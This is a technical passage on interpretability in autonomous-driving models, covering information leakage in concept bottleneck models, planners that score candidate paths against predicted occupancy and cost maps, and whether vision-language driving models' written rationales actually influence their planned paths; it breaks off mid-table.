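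A hypothetical driving model has one concept, "pedestrian", and encounters two kinds of scene with a person standing at the kerb. The recorded drivers slow to 20 km/h on residential streets and continue at 40 km/h on main roads. The model has no concept for road type, so if the pedestrian score is 0.625 in both scenes, the planner's best estimate is 30 km/h, which is wrong by 10 km/h every time.

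Joint training can remove this error without adding a concept. The concept network learns to output 0.61 on residential streets and 0.64 on main roads, and the display shows "pedestrian" for both values. The planner learns to choose 20 km/h when the value is below 0.625 and 40 km/h when it is above.

This code raises the average concept error in training by only 0.0003. The usual concept error for a pedestrian who is present is −ln(score), which averages 0.4703 over the two coded scores, compared with 0.4700 if both were 0.625. The code also lets the planner output a perfect speed, so training will favour it unless λ is enormous.

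Suppose a tester on the residential street raises the score to 1.0 to indicate that the pedestrian is definitely there. If the planner applies its rule to the new value, it treats the street as a main road and speeds up to 40 km/h.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates the same mechanism with cats and dogs. A network can score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and the reverse for dogs, although both animals have fur and tails. A person reading the scores can't tell whether a value reflects the concept or encodes something else.

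Leakage can occur without joint training. A soft score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it varies with many other properties of the image. Main roads might produce slightly higher pedestrian scores because their backgrounds are plainer, and a planner trained afterwards could learn to use that difference to recognize main roads.

Engineers can also add a side channel, a direct connection from the image to the decision network, so the bottleneck no longer limits what information reaches that network. Koh and colleagues point out that nobody can change one concept in isolation in such a model, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept.

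### What zero leakage would mean

Let A be the planner's decision, Z the latent features that reach the planner, and C the named concepts. The conditional mutual information between the decision and the features, given the concepts, is:

I(A; Z | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | C, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(A | C) is the uncertainty about the decision given only the concepts, and H(A | C, Z) is the uncertainty given the latent features as well. In the kerb example, if the two road types are equally common, "pedestrian" leaves one bit of uncertainty about the speed. The exact score removes that bit, so the leakage in those scenes is one bit.

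A value of zero would mean that the latent features contain no information about the decision beyond what the named concepts provide. Testing the planner on every relevant combination of concepts would then cover all its responses to the scene. Zero would not mean that the concepts are correct or that the decisions are safe. A real planner also receives ego status and a route command, so these have to be held fixed along with the concepts.

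Many planners are deterministic. For them, H(A | C, Z) is zero if Z includes everything they receive, and the leakage equals H(A | C), the variation in the plan among scenes with the same named outputs. An assessor can estimate this from driving logs by grouping frames with matching displays, speeds and commands, and sorting the plans into classes such as "brake", "slow" and "keep speed". Exact matches are rare in real traffic, so a simulator that changes only the background would help.

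Havasi and colleagues use a related quantity, I(Y; X | C), where Y is the correct answer, X is the whole image, and C is the set of concepts. It is zero when the concepts capture everything in the image that bears on the answer. When it is above zero, a network restricted to the concepts loses some accuracy, and training rewards any leak that recovers that accuracy.

### Experiments on leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee x-ray models with a single concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of one concept gave an error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single score evidently contained much more information than its one concept, and they concluded that "there is no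 concept bottleneck". Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as predicting from the true concept values.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that information can also leak when the concept and decision networks are trained separately. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept network to score "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true answer to both was always no, so it could not help distinguish odd digits from even ones. A decision network trained on the scores still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

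Another test used data generated from three independent yes-or-no facts, and the jointly trained network had to predict whether at least two were true. It had concepts for only two of the facts. Knowing those two settles the answer half the time and leaves even odds otherwise, so half a bit of uncertainty remains on average. Predicting from the true values of the two facts gave an AUC (the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of 0.875. The network reached 0.999, so the scores meant to describe those two facts also carried almost all of the missing half-bit.

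A little evidence comes from networks that act rather than classify. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trained agents with concept bottlenecks to cooperate in a simulated kitchen. Replacing their concept estimates with the true values made them perform very slightly worse. The paper interprets this as a sign of some leakage, since correct information should otherwise have helped.

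Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each latent component to contain its concept but does not require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

To measure this, they left some known facts off the concept list and checked how much the latent features revealed about them. The leakage figures below are the share of uncertainty about those facts that the features removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed. Their remedy penalises any part of a latent component that its concept can't predict, and the minimal model applies this penalty at its strictest setting.

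| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (images of a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple 3D scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

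On the first two datasets, the concepts are very weak predictors of the answer, so the standard model's near-perfect accuracy must have come from leaked information. Checking the concepts would not have exposed the leak, because every model predicted them with 100% accuracy.

The method finds only the facts that a tester thinks to look for. On Shapes3D, the minimal model at its weakest setting showed 2.5% leakage but still named every object's shape correctly, although the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy. The features most likely carried the shape itself, while the leakage test looked for floor and wall colour. A driving assessor who tests for road type and weather could likewise miss a leak about something else.

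Other measures can also miss information that bypasses the named outputs. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scores how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than the concept's true value does. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 and an energy-based design scored 0.0017, but the second score is low because that design predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. PARA-Drive's boxes could also appear leak-free by this measure, so an assessor has to trace the model's connections before measuring leakage.

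*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on true concepts and another on predicted concepts. If the second performs better, the paper counts the difference as leakage. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate the leaked information directly, mostly on synthetic data, and find that the estimate depends on which classifier they use.

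*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage without a list of suspected facts. It retrains the model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, so the labels carry no information about the image or the answer. If the model still gets answers right more often than chance, the information must have leaked. The test shows whether a model can leak information when trained this way, which may differ from what the original model does.

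### Remedies and their cost

Independent training prevents the decision network from learning to use extra information encoded in the predicted scores, because the network never sees those scores during training. In bird classification, independent training raised the error from 19.9% to 24.0%.

A more direct way to limit leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the decision, so that 0.61 and 0.64 both become 1. Shin and colleagues (2023) write in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that these hard concepts prevent leakage but reduce accuracy. In Almudévar and colleagues' comparison, one such design scored 68.9% on CIFAR-10, while the standard model scored 73.8%. On MPI3D, the scores were 24.2% and 99.9%.

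Hard concepts, which are rounded to yes or no, are less effective at blocking extra information when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a lot of information about handwritten digits. A driving model's occupancy grid of 200 by 200 cells has 40,000 values, so even after rounding, a jointly trained network could use cells far from the road to pass other facts to the planner.

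The minimal model avoids rounding, but its results on photographs are discouraging for driving. On CIFAR-10 it lost about three points of accuracy and removed hardly any leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is difficult when images vary a lot, as street scenes do. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues propose Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off. They report soft scores without leaked information.

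Havasi and colleagues accept that the concepts may be incomplete and put the remaining information in a separate, declared side channel next to hard concepts. A small extra network estimates what the side channel would contain given the concepts alone, so engineers can also run the model without the channel's own information. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of completeness:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

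A score of 1 means that the concepts contain all the relevant information in the image, so an assessor who saw a score of 0.6 would know that 40% of that information lies outside the named outputs.

### Boxes, queries and BEV features

UniAD's planner reads the bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid and the ego query, a learned vector that represents the car itself. Both can carry information that doesn't appear in the model's named outputs. The bounding boxes are decoded from the model's internal features, and the planner doesn't take them as input. UniAD therefore has no concept bottleneck, which is a layer that would limit the planner to the information in the named outputs.

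Even without a connection to the BEV grid, the planner can still receive information through the queries that the named outputs don't show. Training requires that a box can be decoded from a track query but does not penalise anything else the query contains. This fits PARA-Drive's finding that a planner does far better with queries than with decoded boxes, though the missing lanes explain some of the gap. Planners that score candidate paths against a predicted occupancy map come closer to relying only on a named output.

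Some driving models use named concepts. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) predicts control values, such as a forward distance of 40 metres, from scores for phrases such as "clear skies" and "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity". Knowing only whether each phrase applies could not distinguish 40 metres from 35. The model presumably infers the exact distance from small differences in the scores, which carry information beyond the meaning of the phrases.

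The model in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (Sawada and Nakamura, 2022) chooses actions such as "stop" and "left" from labelled concepts, such as "traffic light is red", and from extra concepts that it learns without labels. By design, the extra concepts let information affect the action without passing through the labelled ones. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) uses no named concepts. It trains the network to produce sparse, localised features that show which image regions contributed to a command, but not what information the network took from them.

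### CW-Net on a real car

Researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional tested a concept layer, CW-Net, on a real car. According to MIT News, the aim is to help people anticipate a vehicle's mistakes. Motional lists the work as a 2026 paper in *Nature*.

In the earlier preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) started with a planner that computes a latent vector for each candidate path, turns the vector into a reward and picks the path with the highest reward. They replaced the reward layer with a concept classifier, followed by a new reward layer that takes only the concept scores as input. They trained the two together, using driving scenario labels for the classifier and training the new reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner.

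The CW-Net paper calls the model's explanations "causally faithful". This is right in one respect, because the concept scores are the reward layer's only input and so determine the choice of path, unlike a box in PARA-Drive. But a faithful explanation also requires each score to measure the concept it is named after, and CW-Net combines soft scores with joint training, the conditions under which Margeloiu and colleagues found the most leakage.

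According to the preprint, its models detected their eight to ten concepts poorly. The average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31, and the score for cyclists was 0.00. Average precision was 23%, so most reports of a concept were wrong. Yet the accuracy of the path ranking was 0.94 to 0.95. If the ranking depends only on the concept scores, those scores probably contain other information that is useful for ranking.

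The design suggests how this could happen. The model gives each candidate path its own concept scores, but a label such as "approaching pedestrians" may apply equally to all the candidates in a scene. If the scores reflected only the label, they would be identical, and the reward layer could not rank the paths. Low F1 scores can also come from rare concepts or a badly chosen threshold, so these figures don't prove leakage. Kenny and colleagues could test for it by rounding the concept scores before the reward layer and measuring how much worse the ranking gets.

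In one of the road cases, involving a concept labelled CLOSE, the car ran a different version in which the concept classifier worked in parallel and the planner did not use its output. The claim of causal faithfulness can't apply to this explanation because it was a diagnostic display.

The display may still have helped the driver. People can learn to predict a car's behaviour from any signal that reliably accompanies it, and the paper's main claim is about the driver's understanding. The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the project's website calls the system a proof of concept, tested in limited scenarios with one type of planner, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities.

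### The case for letting some information through

A fixed list of concepts leaves out things a driver needs to notice, such as a police officer's hand signal, a mattress on the road, or a ball rolling out from behind a van. A planner that received only boxes for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians would have no information about any of these. UniAD's planner can attend to cars its tracker missed, but only because some information bypasses the boxes.

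*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On bird photographs, an independently trained model with 22 concepts identified 47.6% of species. A model with 500 additional unlabelled features identified 73.3% and predicted the concepts about as well.

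Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra features supply what the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in a known place, so that a person can still correct it. To encourage this, the training adds a third term:

total error = decision error + λ₁ × concept error + λ₂ × (decision error after inserting the true concepts)

With this term, correcting concepts improved the decisions of leaky models, whereas without it such corrections had no effect. The decision layer also weighted concepts much as it did in the model without leakage. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for a species, close to the 4.45 shared by two leak-free models trained with different random seeds. Without the term, they shared 2.01.

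The argument about accuracy is convincing, but the model with extra features gives an assessor less evidence than a bottleneck would. It was right on at least a quarter of the photographs where the leak-free model was wrong, and the named concepts can't fully account for those decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage helping networks learn misleading shortcuts is a legitimate concern, but sets it aside because it isn't specific to concept models. It still matters a great deal for a vehicle.

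A successful correction also does not prove that a model relies on its named outputs when it runs by itself. Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with the intervention term, which inserts the true concepts during training, but without the concept error term, so nothing directly trained it to predict the concepts itself. The network still responded properly when someone inserted true concepts, although its own values for those concepts were only moderately accurate, with an average AUC of 0.81. A planner could likewise brake correctly whenever a tester inserts a pedestrian and still rely on other features when it drives by itself.

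Engineers could limit the risk by letting the extra features make a plan more cautious but never less. The car could then brake for a mattress that appears only in the BEV features, but those features could not cancel braking for a pedestrian who has a bounding box. Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, so testers would still have to measure how often the extra features triggered it.

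## Planners that score trajectories against predicted occupancy and cost maps

UniAD's planner turns latent features directly into waypoints, so nothing limits it to the information in the named outputs. Other planners generate a set of candidate paths that the car could physically follow, assign each a cost, and follow the one with the lowest cost. If the cost depends only on outputs that people can read, such as an occupancy grid, all the information used to choose among the paths passes through those outputs, and an assessor can work out how the plan will respond to them.

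Some planners of this type calculate the cost from predicted occupancy with a written formula, while others have a network predict it from latent features. Both produce coloured overhead maps of the road, and researchers call both interpretable, so an assessor has to check what the cost is calculated from.

### The learned cost volume of the Neural Motion Planner

The Neural Motion Planner (NMP), which a team from Uber and the University of Toronto first presented in 2019, predicts the cost directly. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, describe a network that takes in ten lidar sweeps and a detailed road map and then splits into two branches. One branch produces boxes around other vehicles and forecasts their movement. The other produces a cost volume, a stack of grids covering the next three seconds in half-second steps. Each cell holds a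 number for how bad it would be for the car to be there at that time. The cost of a path s is the sum of the numbers along it:

cost(s) = Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the car's position at time t, and cₜ is the grid for that time. The boxes don't appear in the formula, so deleting the box around a stopped car would leave the plan unchanged, as in PARA-Drive.

NMP's cost volume determines the plan, so raising the cost in the right cells would make the car take another path. But nobody can measure how accurate the cost volume is, because there is no true cost to compare it with. A high cost ahead might come from a stopped car, a red light or a quirk of the training data. An assessor can check NMP's boxes, but they have no effect on the plan.

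Training with detection labels barely reduced collisions. Without the labels, 1.42% of plans hit another vehicle within three seconds, and with them 1.40% did. The labels did reduce crossings of solid yellow lines, from 3.85% to 3.26%. Collisions fell to 0.78% only when Zeng and colleagues added a training penalty for paths that collide or break traffic rules. They compare the model without labels to the final model, which has both the labels and the penalty, and this overstates the benefit of the labels.

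*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) applies the same idea to cameras. Its network predicts a cost map and uses it to score 1,000 template paths.

### Costs calculated from predicted occupancy

Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020), in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, objected that NMP's planner "might ignore detections or motion forecasts". Their model, P3, predicts occupancy for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians over the next five seconds, in cells 0.4 metres wide. It then calculates a safety cost for each candidate path τ:

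safety cost(τ) = Σₜ Σₖ [ aₖ × oₖ(τ, t, 0) + bₖ × oₖ(τ, t, λ) × v(τ, t) ]

The value oₖ(τ, t, λ) is the highest probability of a road user of class k being in any one of the cells that the car, with a margin of λ around it, would cover at time t. The car's speed is v, and aₖ and bₖ are learned weights. The first term penalises driving through cells that may be occupied, and the second penalises driving fast close to them.

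P3 adds costs for leaving the lane, speeding, running red lights, discomfort and slow progress. These costs use the road map, the route, traffic-light states and the car's own motion. No cost term takes latent features as input, so those features can influence the choice of path only through the occupancy grid.

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) extended this design to driving without a detailed map. It predicts the drivable area, the position and direction of nearby lanes, the junctions and a route, along with occupancy and motion. Each prediction enters the cost through a written formula. For example, the cost of leaving the road is the highest probability, among the cells under the car, that the ground isn't drivable. UniAD's occupancy step has no such term. MP3 also penalises speed where the predicted lanes are uncertain. Its cost doesn't use latent features either, although MP3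 relies on a separate system to recognise traffic lights.

The cost formula in *QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) contains latent features only inside the function that predicts occupancy. QuAD generates candidate paths first, then predicts occupancy only at points on and around them. After merging points that lie close together, it needs tens of thousands of predictions instead of millions. The planner never computes a full occupancy grid, and the grids in the paper's figures are extra predictions made for illustration. An assessor should log the points the planner used, because a grid drawn afterwards samples different ones.

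ST-P3, a camera-based model from 2022, is less strict. It combines costs calculated from predicted occupancy and road layout with a cost that the network learns directly, as in NMP. A small network then adjusts the lowest-cost path using features from the front camera, partly to account for traffic lights. Changing the occupancy grid can change ST-P3's choice, but latent features can outweigh the grid during scoring and move the path afterwards. An assessor would have to check the adjusted path against the grid, because ST-P3 scores paths only before the adjustment.

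### A worked example with three paths

Take the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van, 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Suppose the planner has three candidates: keep going, steer into the next lane, or brake hard. To keep the arithmetic short, this example has one class of road user, no speed term and invented numbers:

cost = 100 × Σₜ (highest occupancy under the car at time t) + other costs

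The other costs, for comfort, lane-keeping and progress, total 0 for keeping going, 12 for steering and 30 for braking. Only the position at two seconds matters, because that is when a car that keeps its speed would reach the pedestrian's position. The grid's occupancy probability at that moment is 0.60 in the car's own lane and 0.10 in the next lane, which the pedestrian may have reached.

| Path | Grid as predicted | One cell in the next lane raised to 0.30 | Pedestrian missing from the grid |
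|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 60 + 0 = 60 | 60 + 0 = 60 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Steer into the next lane | 10 + 12 = 22 | 30 + 12 = 42 | 0 + 12 = 12 |
| Brake hard | 0 + 30 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| Planner's choice | Steer | Brake | Keep going |

With the grid as predicted, the car steers around the pedestrian. Raising one cell in the next lane from 0.10 to 0.30 makes it brake instead. The car switches at 0.18, because 100 × 0.18 + 12 = 30. An assessor can calculate this threshold from the weights before running any test.

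In the last column, the perception network has missed the pedestrian. The planner applies its formula correctly but relies entirely on the grid, so it drives into the pedestrian even though braking was among the candidates. UniAD's planner might still have braked, since it can get information about the pedestrian from the BEV features.

The car would also keep going if the grid showed the pedestrian at a low probability. With a probability of 0.10 in the car's lane and zero in the next, keeping going would cost 10 and steering 12. Sadat and colleagues stress that P3 has no confidence threshold, so even unlikely objects reach the planner. This is an advantage over UniAD's tracker, but the cost weights still create a threshold below which the car doesn't react. In this example it is 0.12 if the next lane is free, and 0.30 if traffic blocks that lane and the only alternative is to brake.

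P3 can also respond before the pedestrian appears, because it predicts separate occupancy layers for road users hidden from the sensors. Suppose it predicts a probability of 0.05 that someone is behind the van, within the safety margin of the car's path, and that b is 10. At each time step, the speed term is 10 × 0.05 × 13.9, or about 6.9, at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and about 4.2 at 30 km/h. Slowing down lowers the total by about 8.3 over three steps, so the planner slows if the added penalties for lost progress and comfort are smaller than that. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua wanted society to have a say in this trade-off, and in P3 a regulator could inspect the few weights and the probability that determine it.

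### How training sets the weights

Researchers learn the weights from human driving, using a max-margin loss. It requires the human driver's path h to be cheaper than every other candidate by some margin. P3's version is:

loss = max over τ of [ R(h) − R(τ) + m(τ) + Σₜ [ Sₜ(h) − Sₜ(τ) + dₜ(τ) ]₊ ]₊

Sₜ is the safety cost at time t, R is the sum of all the other costs, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The margin m(τ) grows with the distance between τ and the human path. The margin dₜ(τ) applies if τ collides at time t and grows with the severity of the collision. The loss is zero once the human path has a lower cost than every candidate by the required margins. Until then, each training step adjusts the model using the candidate that violates the margins the most.

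The inner brackets apply to each moment separately, so a very high safety cost at one moment can't make up for a low one at the moment of a collision. A large discomfort cost R(τ) still can, because it is subtracted inside the outer brackets, so the loss can reach zero even when a colliding path has too low a safety cost.

NMP uses a similar loss to shape its whole cost volume, whereas P3 uses it to set a short list of weights. P3's training also keeps every weight above zero, so raising the occupancy of one class in a cell, with nothing else changed, cannot lower the cost of any path. An assessor can prove this for every possible grid from the formula alone, but testers could only sample the responses of a network that turns latent features into waypoints.

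In P3, the planning loss also changes the occupancy predictions, so joint training risks leakage. MP3 and QuAD avoid this by freezing perception before learning the planner's weights. Separate training seems to perform only slightly worse. In P3's ablation, 1.96% of plans collided within five seconds when occupancy and planning were trained separately, compared with 1.78% when they were trained together.

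### Comparisons with a learned cost volume

Three of these papers compare their model with NMP, whose cost comes straight from latent features:

| Test | Measure | NMP | Planners that score predicted occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadat and colleagues, recorded city driving | Plans that collide within 5 s | 5.22% | P3: 1.78% |
| Casas and colleagues, recorded city driving | Plans that collide within 5 s | 5.18% | MP3: 2.07% |
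| Casas and colleagues, 164 simulated scenarios | Scenarios completed without an error | 22.6% | MP3: 74.4% |
| Biswas and colleagues, about 200 simulated highway scenarios | Scenarios with a collision | 14.2% | QuAD: 2.1%, P3: 6.8%, OccFlow: 30.5% |

In most of these comparisons, the planners with written costs are much safer. Sadat and colleagues suggest that P3 did better because it uses its perception outputs consistently in planning, but they also mention a simpler reason, which is that P3 checks every cell the car would cover, whereas NMP checks only the position of the car's centre. NMP could therefore fail to penalize a path that clips a parked car, and fixing this would not require readable outputs.

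In MP3's closed-loop test, much of the gap between MP3 and NMP came from navigation. The original NMP receives no command to turn or go straight, and it left the intended route in 64% of scenarios. A version with commands left it in 48%, and MP3 in 15%. Navigation doesn't account for the whole difference, though, because MP3 without its route prediction still succeeded in 47% of scenarios, twice NMP's rate.

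OccFlow is the most useful entry for an assessor because it shows that calculating the cost from a readable grid does not make a car safe if the grid is poor. In QuAD's tests, OccFlow and P3 both predicted occupancy grids and used the same type of planner to score paths against them, but different networks produced the grids. OccFlow collided in about 58 scenarios, twice as many as NMP, while P3 collided in about 13.

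Hand-written costs also have to be good. Zeng and colleagues tested a planner that generated its candidates as NMP does but used fixed costs: 255 inside a detected box, 0 on the road ahead and 100 everywhere else. It collided in 2.21% of cases within three seconds, compared with 0.78% for NMP. The fixed costs are easier to interpret than NMP's, but they are very crude and were not tuned to human driving.

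Casas and colleagues also replaced MP3's predicted map and route with the true ones and relearned the weights. The success rate rose from 74.4% to 84.8%, but the average distance per collision fell from 1,037 to 685 metres. They explain that leaving the route is sometimes the easiest way to avoid another vehicle, and a car given the true route stays on it. Correcting an output that constrains the plan can therefore make collisions more frequent, so an assessor should repeat the collision tests after any improvement to the map.

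Raquel Urtasun is an author of all four papers, and the city tests used company recordings, so outside researchers can't repeat them. The closest independent evidence is Look's test of textbook planners on UniAD's decoded outputs.

### Later planners that predict the score

SparseDrive combines a learned score with a written rule. Its network uses latent features to propose several paths for the car and predict a score for each. According to Sun and colleagues, the model then sets the score to zero for any path that collides with the forecast movement of another road user, and it drives the path with the highest remaining score. Latent features still determine which paths are proposed and which of the remaining ones is chosen.

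The veto lowered SparseDrive's collision rate on nuScenes from 0.12% to 0.08%, a difference of only two or three frames. If every proposed path collides with a forecast, every score is zero, and the rule as described can't rank a gentle collision above a severe one. P3's graded costs would still rank the paths. An assessor should check whether SparseDrive's code has this gap.

*Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with several heads that learns from human driving and from rule-based programs. During training, the programs check each path in a fixed set for collisions, departures from the road and similar faults, and the heads learn to predict the results. After training, the heads predict the scores from latent features, without the programs. The paper presents this approach as an improvement on checking paths after the network has produced them, and the model won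 a challenge based on NAVSIM.

These predicted scores are easier to check than NMP's cost volume, because a tester can work out from a recording whether a path would have hit a pedestrian and compare the result with the score. But when a score is wrong, the tester can't tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or misjudged the distance between the pedestrian and the path. P3 calculates that distance geometrically, so the mistake must be in the grid.

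A predicted score can also depend on the wrong inputs. In GTRS, the traffic-light score responded to features for a car ahead. This can't happen in P3, because its traffic-light cost depends only on the state of the light, the map and the path.

Researchers are still developing path scorers. *CRAFT* (2026) lists DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 among recent ones, and *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) proposes learning costs over the futures that the car can reach. *SafeDrive* (2026) predicts how likely each path is to end in a collision, with which road user and when, and re-ranks the candidates accordingly. In one example, the path with the highest initial score led to a collision, and re-ranking chose a safe one. A prediction that specifies the road user and the time is much more informative than a single score for the whole scene. To judge how far to trust it, an assessor would need to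 know whether SafeDrive calculates the likelihood from decoded positions and paths or predicts it from latent features.

### What an assessor can verify

With P3, MP3 or QuAD, a tester can evaluate the planner without a camera or lidar, much as in a modular stack. The tester supplies made-up occupancy values, such as a 0.3 probability of a pedestrian at 25 metres, and checks which path the planner picks. Each test takes little computation, so testers can cover many distances, speeds and probabilities, and use the formula to reason about the values in between.

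The candidate trajectories can also be listed. NMP's candidates brake at no more than 5 m/s², although a car on a dry road can brake at about 7 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h takes about 19 metres at the lower rate and 14 metres at the higher one. If a pedestrian is 25 metres ahead, the lower limit cuts the time available for detection and planning from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds, however good the cost volume is.

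MP3 takes its candidate trajectories from about 150 hours of human driving, grouped by the car's current speed, acceleration and steering. Ordinary driving contains few emergency stops, so an assessor should check that every group includes one. P3 and QuAD build their candidates around the lanes on a map. This covers normal driving efficiently but could leave out an escape onto the hard shoulder.

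The accuracy of the grid still has to be measured, and the planner's weights help specify what to measure. In the worked example, the car ignores a pedestrian whose predicted probability is below 0.12, or below 0.30 if the next lane is blocked. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the network assigns a real pedestrian within braking distance a probability below the relevant threshold. An average score over the whole grid would not show this, because most cells are empty and far from the car's path.

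The learned weights need a separate review because they come from imitating drivers, and nobody chose the risk they imply. There are few enough to print on a page. An engineer can calculate, for instance, how likely a collision must be before the planner accepts an uncomfortable stop, and can raise the collision weight if that probability is too high. A higher weight will also make the car brake more often for things that aren't there. It won't help with a pedestrian who is missing from the grid, because the weight is then multiplied by zero. Only a separate safety checker with its own source of information could catch that error.

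## Written explanations from vision-language driving models

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, generate both a path and a sentence such as "Slow down because a pedestrian is stepping out from behind the van". This text is often called a rationale, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. To build a VLA model, engineers start with a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They then add a way to produce a path.

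An explanation such as "the car is slowing because of a pedestrian" contains two claims. The first is that a pedestrian is there, which a tester can check against the images, as they would a predicted bounding box. The second is that the pedestrian is the reason the car is slowing. This depends on what happened inside the network, so a tester can't confirm it by reading the explanation.

### Text before, beside and after the path

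If x is everything the model receives (images, the car's recent motion and any instructions), r the text and a the path, a model that generates the text first works in two steps:

text: r ~ p(r | x)

path: a ~ p(a | r, x)

The text can influence the path because r appears in the second step. But x appears there too, so the network can learn to plan from the images and the car's motion and ignore the text. The text would be a bottleneck only if the second step were p(a | r), and a planner given only a sentence or two could hardly steer accurately.

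Other models generate the text alongside the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some produce both from shared visual features, so the text may explain the action after the fact. OmniDrive is one example, because its planning head doesn't take the generated reasoning as input.

A model can also generate text after the path. In *ALN-P3* (Ma, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), a fast planner similar to UniAD produces the path, and a slower language model generates an explanation from the planner's features, including the planned path. The two are trained to agree, but the planner runs without the language model on the road, so deleting the explanation can't change the path, just as deleting a box can't in PARA-Drive.

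### EMMA, LINGO-2 and DriveLM

Waymo's EMMA is Google's Gemini model with further training for driving. It represents everything except the camera images as text, including the route command, the car's status, the positions of objects and the planned path. Waymo's researchers trained it to name the critical objects and state a driving decision before giving the path, and reported that this reasoning improved planning by 6.7% in an internal test. EMMA generates the rationale and then the path's coordinates in one sequence of tokens, so the rationale can affect the path, but the images can also affect it directly.

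LINGO-2, which Wayve presented in 2024, feeds camera images, the route, the current speed and the speed limit into a language model that generates both a path and a commentary. An assessor would need to find out which the released version generates first, since a commentary generated after the path can't have influenced it.

DriveLM breaks reasoning about nuScenes scenes into a graph of questions and answers, covering perception, then prediction, then planning. According to *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025), a person selects which earlier answers to pass on to the planning question. This gives an assessor a clear record of the text the planning step received, but manual selection doesn't suit a moving car, and the repeated questions take time. If the planning step can still access the images, the plan may also depend on information that isn't in the earlier answers.

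### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

NVIDIA has published the most detail about its Alpamayo models. Its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language model that reads two seconds of camera images and the car's recent motion, then generates a short "chain of causation", such as a decision to nudge right because construction barriers block part of the lane. A second network, the action expert, produces the path by refining random noise in five to ten steps into 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature values, one pair for each tenth of a second. A simple model of vehicle motion converts these values into positions.

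The action expert receives the written explanation as latent vectors rather than words. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* that each of its layers attends to the full cache of the matching layer in the vision-language model. The cache holds vectors for the images, the car's past motion, the prompt and the generated text. The text vectors can also contain image information, because the network attends to the images when computing them. Even an action expert that attended only to the text vectors could therefore receive information that the words leave out.

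To write the training text, annotators, or GPT-5 for most of the data, first identify possible causes in the two seconds before a decision. They then look at the following six seconds to see what the driver did, and write a sentence connecting the causes to the action. NVIDIA chose this order to stop labels from citing events that the driver couldn't yet have seen. The labels are still an outsider's account of a human driver's action, written with knowledge of that action. A model that imitates them well generates plausible explanations of driving, but the labels contain no information about the model's own computation.

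### The reported gains from reasoning

NVIDIA compared models trained to produce only a path with models trained to produce a written explanation and then a path. The error below is the average distance between the human path and the closest of six predicted paths over about six seconds.

| Test | Path only | Text, then path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes, 0.5 billion parameters, no route given | 0.971 m | 0.955 m |
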